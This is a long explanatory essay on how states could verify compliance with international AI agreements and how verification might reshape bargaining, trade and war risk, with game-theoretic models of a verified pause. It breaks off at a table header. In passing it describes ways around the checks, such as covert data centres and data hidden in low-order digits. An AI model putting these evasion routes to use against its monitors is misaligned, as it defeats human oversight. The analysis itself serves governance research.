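# How AI Verification Could Change Economic and Political Relations Among States

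## What AI verification is and how it could affect states

AI verification is any process one party uses to assess whether another is following an agreed rule on artificial intelligence. The rule might cap the size of the models a country trains, require a safety test before release, or limit what a buyer may do with imported chips. Researchers call the party that shows its compliance the Prover and the party that checks it the Verifier. Two states under the same rule each take both roles. Verification is hard because the best evidence of compliance (the model, its training data, the code) is usually what the Prover most wants to keep private. Arms control involves the same tradeoff between transparency and security.

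No states have yet set up an international system of this kind for AI. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, writes that progress in verification may shape the AI industry, the structure of the global economy and the character of relations among states. Nobody can test that claim by observation, so the case for or against it has to rest on bargaining theory, the record of arms control, today's trade in chips and a few small technical trials. Any such effects would depend on what the checks could do.

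Verification cannot make one party certain that another is complying with an agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence in another's compliance, which leaves open how much confidence is enough. A practical standard is workable verification, meaning checks that reveal a serious breach in time to respond, at a financial cost and loss of secrecy that all parties accept. Confidence-building measures such as hotlines reduce misunderstanding between rivals but do not show whether either side is complying.

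### Checking with and without permission

States can check some of each other's AI activity without consent by photographing building sites from satellites, tracing chip sales, and stealing documents. Harack, Trager and colleagues note in *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025) that states relied on unilateral checks like these for every agreement limiting nuclear weapons until the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles.

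Satellites can reliably detect only large AI data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the lower limit at about 10 megawatts, the load of some 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. A data centre of that size needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. A 1-megawatt data centre has the same chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and a 100-kilowatt one fits inside a 12-metre container. The 10-megawatt figure relies on a single analysis, in which an image classifier found every site above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may well do better.

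Better pictures would not show what a data centre's chips are computing, because the building looks the same from outside whatever they run. The same hardware can train a forbidden model in the morning and serve customers in the afternoon. Espionage sometimes reveals what the chips are doing, but not reliably, and a state that learns of a breach through a spy may stay silent to protect the source. Harack and colleagues therefore give unilateral checks a supporting role, mainly to catch false or incomplete declarations. They rely chiefly on cooperative checks, in which the Prover declares sites, admits inspectors and installs equipment.

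Nearly all proposals for cooperative checks start from compute, meaning the specialised chips used to train and run AI and the data centres that hold them. The other two inputs, data and algorithms, are harder to check. Anyone can copy data, so a Prover can hardly show that it kept no second copy. An algorithm may fit in an engineer's head and may be a company's most valuable secret. Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, seal and switch off. Few firms can make them. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines, TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory used with them.

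The supply of chips is also finite, which helps with the problem of proving a negative. A Prover cannot show directly that it has no secret project, but it can account for its chip time, and any hours it accounts for cannot have been spent on one. This argument is weaker if the rules don't cover powerful consumer graphics cards, or if better algorithms let a few chips do work that once took many.

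### From a training run to a verdict

Harack and colleagues describe a scheme meant to show that computations followed a rule without revealing the computations themselves. Suppose the rule is that a new model may go into wide use only after passing a test of whether it would help someone build weapons of mass destruction. The two sides first inspect the data centre of the Prover, the side being checked. Together they confirm that its hardware matches the declared design and install sensors that would reveal tampering. They also control every route for data into or out of the centre.

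The Prover then trains its model in private while the hardware issues cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short string, usually a hash, computed from a piece of data. The string reveals nothing useful about the data, and nobody can feasibly find different data that would yield the same string. The Verifier collects these strings as a fingerprint of the training run.

There are two ways to produce commitments that a Verifier would believe. One is confidential computing, a set of hardware features, present in Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, that let agreed code run on private data and reveal only the result. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each processor and publishes certificates that let outsiders recognise the processor's signature. The processor encrypts its working memory, so that even the owner of the building cannot read it, and signs a hash of the software it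 is running. Both sides can read the code beforehand and confirm that the machine is running only that code. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that this still requires some trust, because the protection fails if the chip maker and the data centre operator collude, or if the secret numbers leak. Two companies can usually accept that risk, but a government may not if its rival has legal power over the chip maker.

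The alternative is to put the instruments on the cables. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) specify a gateway that hashes the traffic entering and leaving a data centre. They have not built it. A passive optical splitter gives the Prover a copy of everything sent to the Verifier, so the Prover can confirm that only hashes get out. The Verifier later demands the original data behind a random sample of hashes. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* random checks catch at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks would therefore catch at least one with 96 percent probability, whatever the volume of traffic. Network devices also suit rivals because many can use older, simpler chips that both sides can examine, whereas no known method can map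 the tens of billions of transistors in a leading AI chip without destroying it.

The checks take place in a neutral data centre, a proposed facility that the rivals would build and secure jointly, and in which neither could read the other's data. The Prover sends its model and records there in encrypted form. The facility recomputes the hashes and compares them with the earlier commitments, so any substitution shows up as a mismatch. If the hashes agree, the Verifier's tests run on the true data, both sides learn the result, and the facility deletes everything else. The tests also stay secret. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) explains that a Prover who knew the questions could prepare a model to pass them, and that a test of dangerous biological knowledge may have to contain some of that knowledge.

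The scheme has weaknesses, several of which its designers point out. Software must be able to decide whether a rule was followed, so the scheme can't check vague rules. A Prover might smuggle information out by hiding it in the last digits of numbers, which look like noise. Without other checks, the scheme also can't cover computations that use outside tools such as the Internet. This is a serious gap because AI systems now routinely search the web and operate other software.

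*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into showing that declared uses of compute obey the rules and showing that no undeclared uses exist. Commitments and neutral data centres help a great deal with declared compute, but finding a hidden cluster still depends on supply-chain records, intelligence and whistleblowers. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a regime would fail first at finding hidden clusters. They cite figures showing that public information links 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, and they expect that around a million would remain unaccounted for even after more tracing.

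### What is checkable now

Parts of the scheme already work between companies. In November 2026, Trask and colleagues reported testing a proprietary Google DeepMind model on secret questions inside a protected H100 machine, without either side giving its material to the other. But the evaluators had to accept some Google code that they could not inspect, and Google's own services signed the machine's report on itself. In April 2026, Harack wrote that the method was ready for use at scale, based on an earlier pilot run by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. That seems too optimistic, since the pilot ran GPT-2, a small and long-outdated model, on five rows of data. Harack limits the claim to commercial and other work of low or medium sensitivity, and would not count on today's confidential computing to withstand a determined attack by the United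 States or China.

Protection good enough for state secrets will take longer to develop. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design and deploy network devices after several months of focused work, though they say nobody yet knows how hard or costly this would be at scale. New functions inside AI chips would take several years to design, agree on and spread through the world's stock of chips. They expect a complete system for checking compliance with rules on data centres to take a few years of intense effort, and only if governments want it. Scher and Thiergart likewise find that most mechanisms need years of research, and Baker and colleagues warn that until that work is done, a state could probably get around the technical mechanisms.

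As a stopgap, human inspectors could start counting chips and setting up cameras almost at once. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that is not ready. However, an inspector standing beside a computer learns almost nothing about what it is computing.

How much this matters depends on the agreement. Harack and colleagues sort possible agreements into five families and rate examples of each, once for today and once assuming five years of serious effort.

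| Family of agreement | Example | Verifiable today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Transfer resources | Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources | Work jointly toward an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detect and respond to computational emergencies | No | Maybe |
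| Regulate | Set rules for data centre computations | No | Yes |
| Regulate | Set rules for AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Transfers face "political limits" because a state that gives away chips or know-how must be able to tolerate the risk that the recipient will misuse them, and better cryptography reduces that risk only slightly. Pooling is easier because a joint institution naturally shows its members what it does with their contributions. Only the rating for rules on data centre computations changes from a plain no to a plain yes, and most of the ambitious claims about verification depend on that rating.

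These are expert judgments that no trial between states has tested. They rest on assumptions chosen to make verification hard: developers can spread training across many small sites with little loss, algorithms may improve quickly, armies and spies will use AI for secret work, and treaties may need to cover that work too.

AI-enabled weapons remain among the hardest things to verify even after five years. They move around and operate among a state's most sensitive equipment, and a check that revealed a weapon's position could help an enemy destroy it. As a partial remedy for military data centres, Harack and colleagues suggest inspecting the hardware inside a shipping container, then letting its owner move the container to an undisclosed place under continued monitoring. They offer much less hope for drones and missiles. An agreement could therefore govern how a state trains its models but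 leave it largely free to decide how to use them in battle.

### Three routes to wider effects

Verification could change relations among states by letting rivals make agreements that they cannot make now. Two governments may both prefer mutual restraint to a race but race anyway, because each fears that the other would cheat in secret. Reliable detection, backed by a credible response, can remove that obstacle. States do not always require verification. They accepted a ban on biological weapons with no inspection system, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would threaten them much. But they waited decades to conclude the Chemical Weapons Convention, until they had worked out how to verify compliance. If governments come to see advanced AI as decisive for their security, they will probably insist on verification, as they did for chemical weapons.

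Verification could also affect states through trade, because buyers who can check foreign AI have more reason to trust it. A government might hesitate to run its tax records through a model in another country, but Harack suggests that the supplier could prove which model is answering and that the service cannot retain any data. A single verification system might also show compliance with domestic, regional and international rules, which would lower the cost of selling across borders. Sellers need to trust buyers too. The United States restricts exports of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries, and Baker and colleagues argue that checks on how buyers use each chip could replace some of these sweeping bans, letting companies earn more while still serving the bans' security purpose. Governments would still have to decide whether to accept checks in place of bans.

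Verification could also give leverage to whoever runs the checks. Harack and colleagues describe an arrangement in which a finished model stays locked under two keys, one held by each side, until it passes inspection. They value it as proof of good faith and as pressure on the Prover to clear up any doubts. But a Verifier could abuse this power by withholding its key from a rival that had spent heavily on the model. Control over the licences that keep chips running would create a similar temptation, as would the choice of where to put a neutral data centre.

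The scheme's designers reply that the Prover keeps its own hardware and data, and that several neutral facilities in different jurisdictions could check one another's results. Baker and colleagues are more worried that verification can centralise information and power, and they suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. These safeguards are design choices, so they help only if the weaker states have enough influence to insist on them when the rules are written.

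Harack, the Oxford study's lead author, groups the possible benefits of verification under prosperity, peace and safety. People and countries would buy more AI if they could trust it. Rivals could show that their civilian data centres were not serving their armies, or that nobody was building a superintelligence. Companies could accept costly precautions knowing that their competitors were bearing the same cost. Each benefit is plausible on its own, but they may not all occur together. A safety rule strict enough to reassure a rival might also block a product that would have brought prosperity.

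For this reason, the effect of verification should be distinguished from the effect of the agreement it makes possible. Suppose an agreement would change world output by an amount *A*, good checks raise the chance that states conclude it from *p*₀ to *p*₁, and the checks cost *C*. The expected effect of verification on output is then (*p*₁ − *p*₀)*A* − *C*, ignoring any improvement in compliance with agreements states would have signed anyway. The quality of the checks affects the probabilities and the cost, but does not determine whether *A* is positive or negative.

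The economic effect of verification depends heavily on *A*. Under a verified trade deal, chips that export controls now block would reach foreign buyers on condition that inspectors could confirm their use. Sales would rise, and more countries would have the means to train and run AI. Under a verified pause on frontier development, like the one that *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models, demand for new training capacity would fall, and some of the gains that investors now expect would come later or not at all. The pause might still be the better agreement if it averted a disaster, but its short-run economic effects would be the opposite of the trade deal's, even if the same inspectors used the same neutral data centre to check both.

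## Bargaining theory: when checking compliance lets rivals agree

In a prisoner's dilemma, two rivals race even though both would prefer mutual restraint. Suppose two AI powers must each choose whether to build a dangerous new class of system or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 1, because both have spent heavily and run risks without gaining a lead. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

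Each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although each would have gotten 3 if both had held back. If they faced the choice only once, promising to hold back would not help, because each would gain by breaking the promise and no world government could punish it for doing so.

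### How detection can sustain a promise

Rivals who face the same choice repeatedly can punish each other. Suppose they choose every month, and each holds back until it catches the other racing, then races for good. Whether this threat deters racing depends on the discount factor, *δ*, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a government values next month's payoff relative to this month's. *δ* is low if leaders are impatient or expect the contest to end soon.

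Call the monthly payoff from racing alone *T*, from mutual restraint *R*, and from mutual racing *P*. An honest state collects *R* every month, which is worth *R*/(1 − *δ*) in total. If its rival needs *n* months to catch and answer a breach, a cheat collects *T* for *n* months and *P* from then on. Honesty pays at least as well as cheating when

*δ*^*n* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With the payoffs above, the right-hand side is one half. If the rival responds after one month, a government will stay honest if its discount factor is at least 0.5. The discount factor must be at least 0.89 if the response takes six months, and 0.94 if it takes a year. Faster detection therefore makes a deal possible between less patient governments.

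The more a government can gain by cheating, the sooner its rival must catch it. In this example, a government with a discount factor of 0.9 would stay honest even if its rival needed six months to respond. If the payoff from racing alone rose from 5 to 20, the rival would have to respond within one month. Many people expect a large lead in AI to have a similarly high payoff.

Repeated dealings do not deter cheating if a single successful breach leaves the victim unable to retaliate. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon compares this case to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, though each would most like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of future dealings deters neither of them, because a dead man cannot retaliate. If an AI lead could permanently disarm a rival, checks would have to reveal the breach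 before it succeeded.

The example also assumes that both sides prefer restraint to a race. A government that expects to win might value an open race at 4 instead of 1. It would then refuse to hold back for a payoff of 3, however good the checks were. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* similarly argues that the two sides in arms talks must be open to a deal in principle before the technical problem of enforcing one matters.

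Detecting violations takes people as well as sensors. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) uses "verification" mainly to mean people's ability to check what AI produces, rather than states' ability to check each other. In its model, the cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing power and knowledge accumulate, while human time and experience limit how far the cost of checking the result can fall. Firms then profit from deploying AI agents that nobody has properly checked, and everyone else shares the risk.

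Competing governments could face the same temptation. Inspectors could also face the bottleneck if they had to examine huge amounts of AI-written code before declaring a breach. They might use another AI to check the code, but Catalini and colleagues warn that this creates false confidence when the two systems share blind spots.

### Seeing enough without seeing too much

If checks can sustain restraint, it is puzzling that states so rarely agree to them. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that states spent about 2.2 percent of world output on their militaries in 2016, with few agreed limits. They argue that fear of secret cheating cannot fully explain this, because a state can prove its compliance by letting its rival inspect it. But an inspection would also show the rival things the state wants to keep hidden.

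In the model, one state, which would be the Prover in a verification agreement, can secretly invest in arms and decides whether to admit monitors. The other, which would be the Verifier, can attack, build up its own forces, or offer a better settlement of their dispute in return for restraint. Monitors make cheating easier to catch, but what they learn may also help the Verifier win a war or an arms race.

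The Prover will resist the temptation to cheat if

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*.

Here *λ* is the chance that one period of secret effort succeeds, and *τ* is the chance that the Verifier spots an effort that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the value both sides save by avoiding conflict, which the Verifier can use to reward compliance. *G* is how much better off the Prover would be with the new arms than if caught and punished, and *k* is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward the Prover can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

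Some invented numbers show how much the speed of arming matters. Let *δ* be 0.95, *S* be 2, *G* be 10 and *k* be 0.1. If a secret effort has a 5 percent chance of success in each period, the Verifier must be able to catch it at least about 16 percent of the time. If the chance of success doubles to 10 percent, that minimum rises to about 39 percent. Rapid progress in AI would raise this minimum.

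Monitoring also has a maximum, because if it reveals too much, the Verifier will do better by attacking or arming than by keeping the deal, and the Prover, foreseeing this, will refuse to open up. This is the tradeoff between transparency and security. A deal needs a level of monitoring high enough to catch cheating and low enough to be safe. If the minimum is 39 percent and the Prover can safely allow only 30 percent, the two sides cannot reach a deal, even though both would be better off with one.

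Coe and Vaynman conclude from this that if monitoring revealed nothing of military value, rivals could always reach a deal, even when one of them could quickly acquire a decisive weapon. With perfect monitoring, the Verifier would learn of a breach at once and could respond as it would have without a deal. Until a breach occurred, both sides would save the cost of arming.

That conclusion assumes that monitors sometimes miss cheating but never accuse an innocent state. Real checks on AI would produce some false alarms, for instance when a faulty network device recorded the wrong data. If there were a 2 percent chance of a false alarm each month and any false alarm ended the deal, the deal would last about four years on average. Rivals would need a way to investigate an alarm before they retaliated.

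Privacy-preserving checks could raise the safe maximum. A neutral data centre that reveals only whether a training run followed the rules gives the Verifier little it could use in a war. If such methods let the Prover safely accept a 50 percent chance of detection instead of 30, the deal in the example would become possible. This is the best theoretical reason to think better technology could change what states can agree on.

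The benefit would be much smaller in the search for undeclared data centres. Inspectors might need to enter military bases, and encryption cannot hide what they see there. Even at declared sites, an inventory of chips would show a rival how much computing power a state has and which sites to target with missiles. A Prover that suspected its rival had broken the hardware's protection would have to assume that a private check revealed as much as an open one.

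The risk of inspections also depends on the state being inspected. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer for a country with a free press, whose relevant sites belong to civilian firms with no security role, because outsiders already know much of what inspectors would see. They expect inspections to be riskier for a secretive state whose army runs the sites. Two rivals could therefore accept identical inspections and face quite different risks.

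### Why AI is a hard case

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain why some technologies make this tradeoff worse than others. Inspectors need to see more when a technology's military uses are hard to tell from its civilian ones, and each inspection can expose more secrets unrelated to the agreement when armies and the civilian economy use the technology widely. Vaynman and Volpe coded 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves and compared the results with the record of arms control.

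| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian uses easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: agreements with few technical obstacles | Warships and aircraft: agreements relying on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Military and civilian uses hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, and space weapons from the 1970s: almost no agreements |

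They call the bottom-right corner the "dead zone". Anti-satellite weapons show how a technology can end up there. In the 1960s, American intelligence could easily tell a scientific satellite from a weapon. By the 1980s, a spacecraft built to dock with a satellite and repair it could also sabotage it, and both armies and businesses had come to depend on satellites. Three rounds of talks between the United States and the Soviet Union failed. The Reagan administration concluded that it could not verify a comprehensive ban and that inspections would reveal too much.

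Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone and attempts to control it to fail. Military and civilian AI may differ only in their code, and that code may reveal the workings of many other systems. But their evidence supports this forecast less firmly than they suggest. Their test excluded components such as microprocessors and technologies that only enhance other weapons, yet they describe AI itself as an enabling technology. They are therefore extending a pattern found among weapons to a kind of technology they didn't test. The pattern also rests on only five cases in the dead zone.

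An observer needs to tell military AI from civilian AI only if a rule permits one and forbids the other. A limit on all large training runs avoids that problem, though it also restricts useful civilian research. The forecast is more convincing for rules on AI weapons, because a verifier would have to know what a system was for.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states could regulate behaviour instead of capabilities, for example by forbidding certain kinds of attack and watching for their effects. This would require much less inspection, but states would detect a violation only after it had done its damage. Such rules would therefore suit harms that a state can survive and respond to, but would be little use against a breach that could decide the contest at once.

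### Checks on the present and promises about the future

Verification deals with what Fearon calls an information problem. States sometimes fight because they disagree about their relative strength or resolve and have reasons to mislead each other. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side even odds. Japan could not correct the Russians' mistake by explaining how it planned to win, because that would have made winning harder. A trusted check that showed Japan's strength without revealing its plans might have helped.

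A commitment problem can cause a war even when both sides know everything about each other. Suppose that one state will soon become much stronger. It may sincerely promise not to use its new strength to demand more, but once it is stronger it will gain by doing so, and nobody can hold it to the promise. The declining state may therefore prefer to fight a preventive war now, while it still has a good chance of winning. Fearon stresses that it may do this even if it expects no attack, because it fears the terms it would have to accept later to keep the peace.

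The speed and size of the shift are what matter. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that bargaining can break down when power shifts by more, in a single period, than the two sides would save by avoiding a fight. In one version of the model, a very patient state prefers to fight if

*Δ*(1 − *d*) > *d*,

where *Δ* is the rise in its rival's chance of winning a war and *d* is the share of the disputed value that war would destroy. If war would destroy a tenth of that value, a rise of just over 11 percentage points is enough. If war would destroy half, no rise is large enough, which is one reason to think that nuclear weapons make preventive war over AI less likely. An AI lead that seemed able to neutralise those weapons would weaken that protection.

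Inspectors can show how many chips a state is running today, but not how its government will behave after a breakthrough. A state might comply with every rule while it gained strength, then leave once it no longer needed the agreement. To deal with this danger, an agreement has to limit the growth of power itself or ensure that a state would lose heavily by betraying it later.

### Can the leading state reassure its rival?

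Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, model the second option, in which the leader tries to ensure that betraying its rivals would harm its own interests. They imagine that the United States is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage from AI, meaning the power to get its way on every issue indefinitely. They doubt that such an advantage is possible, but a rival's fear of it could still lead to war.

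The leader in the model is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. It sends a signal of restraint that involves a loss of *m*. Its rival then decides whether to start a preventive war, in which each side would lose *c*. If the rival waits, the leader gains the advantage and decides whether to exploit it. Exploiting it is worth *V* to an aggressive leader and nothing extra to a restrained one. Being exploited is worse for the rival than war.

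Spending money to show good faith does not work in this model. An aggressive leader would also pay, since it wants to avoid a war until it has gained the advantage, and money already spent gives it no reason to keep its word later. A penalty that falls only on a leader who breaks its word can work, provided that *m* is at least as large as *V*. The rival never learns which kind of leader it faces, but it does not need to, because both kinds then keep the promise.

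The leader could create such a penalty through an escrow, handing over assets that it will lose if it breaks its promise. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it does not control, use them remotely, and forfeit them after a breach. Making the penalty big enough would be hard. If advanced AI made the leader enormously rich, a sum that looks large today might mean little to it. A leader strong enough to dominate its rival might also be strong enough to take the chips back.

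In Patell and Guest's model, a restrained leader could also turn aggressive before gaining the advantage. The rival will wait only if the probability of this is no greater than *c* divided by the harm it would suffer from exploitation. If war would do the rival 10 units of harm and exploitation would do 100, it will attack when the probability is above 10 percent. This threshold applies only when the penalty for betrayal is smaller than *V*, the aggressive leader's gain, because a penalty of *V* or more would restrain whoever was in power.

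Patell and Guest conclude that a leader could hardly reassure a rival that was certain the leader would gain an advantage and wanted to exploit it. Reassurance becomes more feasible when the rival doubts either point, because modest measures might then keep its fear below the level at which it would attack. Verification could support reassurance by showing whether the leader had broken its word and should therefore be penalized, but it could not make the penalty large enough.

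### When verification could make war more likely

Accurate checks might provoke a preventive war. A government may wait if it is unsure how far ahead its rival is, but it has a reason to strike if it learns from inspectors that it is about to fall far behind. Powell gives a historical parallel from 1939, when British leaders became more willing to fight as they learned more about Hitler and grew more certain that they could not satisfy him.

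In the AI case, though, the danger comes from the shift in power, which an agreement can limit as well as reveal. Fearon notes that a rising state may want to limit the sources of its own new strength to avoid being attacked. Verification would make such a limit believable. In Coe and Vaynman's model, too, a workable deal removes the motive for preventive attack, because the Verifier no longer expects its rival to arm. Checks tied to limits on AI development are therefore more likely to keep the peace than openness alone, which could frighten a declining state without protecting it.

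Inspectors might also discover a weakness that their own government is tempted to exploit. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the 1991 Gulf War. Coe and Vaynman argue that it did so because it feared the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. AI inspections could reveal a poorly defended data centre, or show that a state's best models were far worse than it had claimed.

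Checks that reveal only whether a state is complying reduce this risk, and so do limits on where and when inspectors can go. Disclosure can also protect the inspected state. Vaynman and Volpe report that West German officials in the 1960s worried that nuclear inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but also saw that inspections would reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb and so give it less reason to attack. This argument is strongest when inspectors can examine the feared activity without seeing much else. It will be weaker if a state runs its civilian and military AI in the same buildings.

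A state may not need proof that its rival has no secret project to decide against attacking. This helps answer the hardest objection, that nobody can provide such proof. Suppose a state believes there is a 30 percent chance that its rival has a hidden project, and would attack if it put the chance above 10 percent. If a search that would find such a project 80 percent of the time finds nothing, the state's estimate should fall to about 8 percent, and it would not attack. If the search would find a project only half the time, the estimate should fall only to about 18 percent, and the state would still attack.

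This reasoning fails if the searching government assumes that its rival is very good at hiding things, because it then learns very little from finding nothing. This happened with Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but had deceived inspectors before. American intelligence agencies treated the lack of direct evidence as what they would expect from a country skilled at concealment, and the United States invaded in 2003.

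## A calculated example: how long a verified pause between two AI powers could hold

The economist Gan calculates how long two AI powers could maintain a voluntary, verified pause. The two countries agree to stop making their best models more capable for three years while continuing their safety research. The leader starts six months ahead of the follower. Inspectors look for secret programmes, and if they find one in time, the other country restarts its own development. Gan offers the calculation as a test for agreements such as Plan A, a proposal for a five-year pause between the United States and China.

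Most of the technical inputs come from *How to pace the US frontier* by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote Plan A. In this scenario, AI developed at full speed takes 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human experts in every scientific field. These inputs are informed guesses, and Gan assumed the values that governments place on each outcome. The dates below are therefore illustrations of how a pause might weaken, not forecasts.

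### What each outcome is worth

In this example, each government values survival at 1 and full strategic control of advanced AI at another 4. If both countries pause or both race, each expects half the control, for a total value of 3. If one country breaks out, meaning that it advances secretly and its rival does not respond, it gets all 5 and the rival keeps 1. In a catastrophe, both lose all of this value. The probability of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a government's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

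| Outcome for a country | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Value if it does | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation: both pause | 0.9 | 3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Breakout: it alone advances | 0.8 | 5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Race: both advance | 0.6 | 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Waiting: only its rival advances | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, these payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries would race.

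The last two payoffs also make the threat of retaliation believable. A country that learns of a breach in time can restart and get 1.0, or keep waiting and get 0.6, so it will restart. The country that cheated then also gets 1.0, because both are back in an open race.

### How much monitoring deters, and how much both will buy

Gan measures monitoring by *m*, the average number of findings a month that inspectors would make about a secret programme while it was running. The response window, *w*, is the number of months in which a finding still comes early enough for the rival to respond. If findings arrive at random at a steady rate, the chance that inspectors find nothing during the window is *e*^(−*mw*). A government will stay honest if cheating pays no more than cooperation:

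3.2 × *e*^(−*mw*) + 1.0 × (1 − *e*^(−*mw*)) ≤ 2.5

Subtracting 1.0 from both sides leaves 2.2 × *e*^(−*mw*) ≤ 1.5. Taking logarithms gives the least monitoring that deters a breakout:

*m* ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/*w* = 0.383/*w*

Each country must also be better off under monitored cooperation than in a race. Each loses 27*m* to monitoring and gains only 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, so neither will agree to more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056, findings a month, which is one every 18 months. The monitoring needed to deter a breakout, 0.383/*w*, reaches this limit at a window of 6.89 months. If the window is any shorter, each country would lose more from that monitoring than it gains from the agreement.

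At the start of the pause the window is 12 months, so a rate of 0.032 findings a month is enough to deter cheating. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a secret programme and would have only a 32 percent chance of finding it in time. This is enough because success would raise a cheat's payoff by only 0.7, from 2.5 to 3.2, while failure would cut it by 1.5. With a 32 percent risk of failure, the expected loss is about equal to the expected gain.

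An attempted breakout would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Deterrence at this level protects a country only from a rival whose values match those assumed here and who calculates correctly. To hold a breakout's chance of success to 10 percent, a government would need 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what either country would pay for. Even if both countries bought all the monitoring they were willing to, inspectors at the start of the pause would catch just under half of breakouts in time.

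Nobody knows whether real inspectors could reach a 32 percent chance. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state actively hides its data centres, outsiders cannot rule out secret sites with the power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, though they think the larger size would be hard to hide. A site with 100,000 such chips would hold about half a percent of the world's frontier AI chips. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of that plan's authors, gives a similar estimate of how much a competent Chinese covert project could divert. That might be nearly enough for a breakout, since the follower in Gan's example does its own research as fast as it could with 1.7 percent of the leader's compute.

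The cost of 27 covers only resources, not the secrets that inspections might expose. Coe and Vaynman consider this exposure the main obstacle to arms control. The agreement could start only if the cost per unit of monitoring were no more than 47, so if the loss of secrets raised the cost by more than about three quarters, there would be no deal at any date. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) is more optimistic about the risk to secrets. It argues that work on superintelligence would be easy to tell apart from most civilian AI and, before it succeeded, would not be part of the economy, so inspectors could leave most of a country's AI alone.

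Gan also assumes that every finding is true and public. In practice, false alarms might become more common because the agreement needs more monitoring as it goes on.

### Why an honest pair might still race

With good monitoring, a country does best by keeping the agreement if it expects its rival to keep it too. If it expects the rival to race, it still does better by racing. At the start of the pause, a country that kept its word while the other cheated could expect a payoff of about 0.73, compared with 1.0 from racing. Both governments could sign the agreement, pay the inspectors and still race because each expected the other to. Gan shows that cooperation can last under certain conditions, but not that governments would choose it.

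Monitoring has turned the prisoner's dilemma into what game theorists call a stag hunt or trust dilemma, in which each side wants to cooperate if the other does. *The Manhattan Trap* treats the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma from the start. In that case verification is easier, because it only has to show each side that the other is holding back. It doesn't have to deter cheating, since neither side wants to cheat an honest partner.

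The right description depends largely on how dangerous governments think winning alone would be. In the example, a lone breakout carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. If governments put that risk above 34 percent, a breakout would be worth less than the 2.5 from cooperation, even if nobody detected it. Evidence that advanced AI is hard to control could then strengthen an agreement more than extra inspectors would.

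### Why the pause weakens with time

The leader's six-month advantage initially gives it 12 months to respond, because the follower's progress slows as it catches up. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which is picking up what the leader has already discovered. Diffusion closes about 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month and supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at first. As the gap narrows, there is less left to copy, and the follower has to rely mostly on its own slower research.

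If the follower's own research ran at a constant speed *a*, and diffusion closed a share *δ* of the gap *G* each month, it would catch a halted leader after

*T* = ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)/*δ* months.

The ratio *δG*/*a* is progress from copying divided by progress from original research. When about four fifths of the follower's progress comes from copying, catching up takes twice as long as the original lead.

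During the pause, though, both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the pace of research. After two years a country has 16 times as much compute, and a secret programme could do its own research four times as fast. The gap between the two countries' best models has not changed, but the follower could then close it in 5.74 months.

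| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings a month needed to deter | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring costs | Better than a race (1.0)? |
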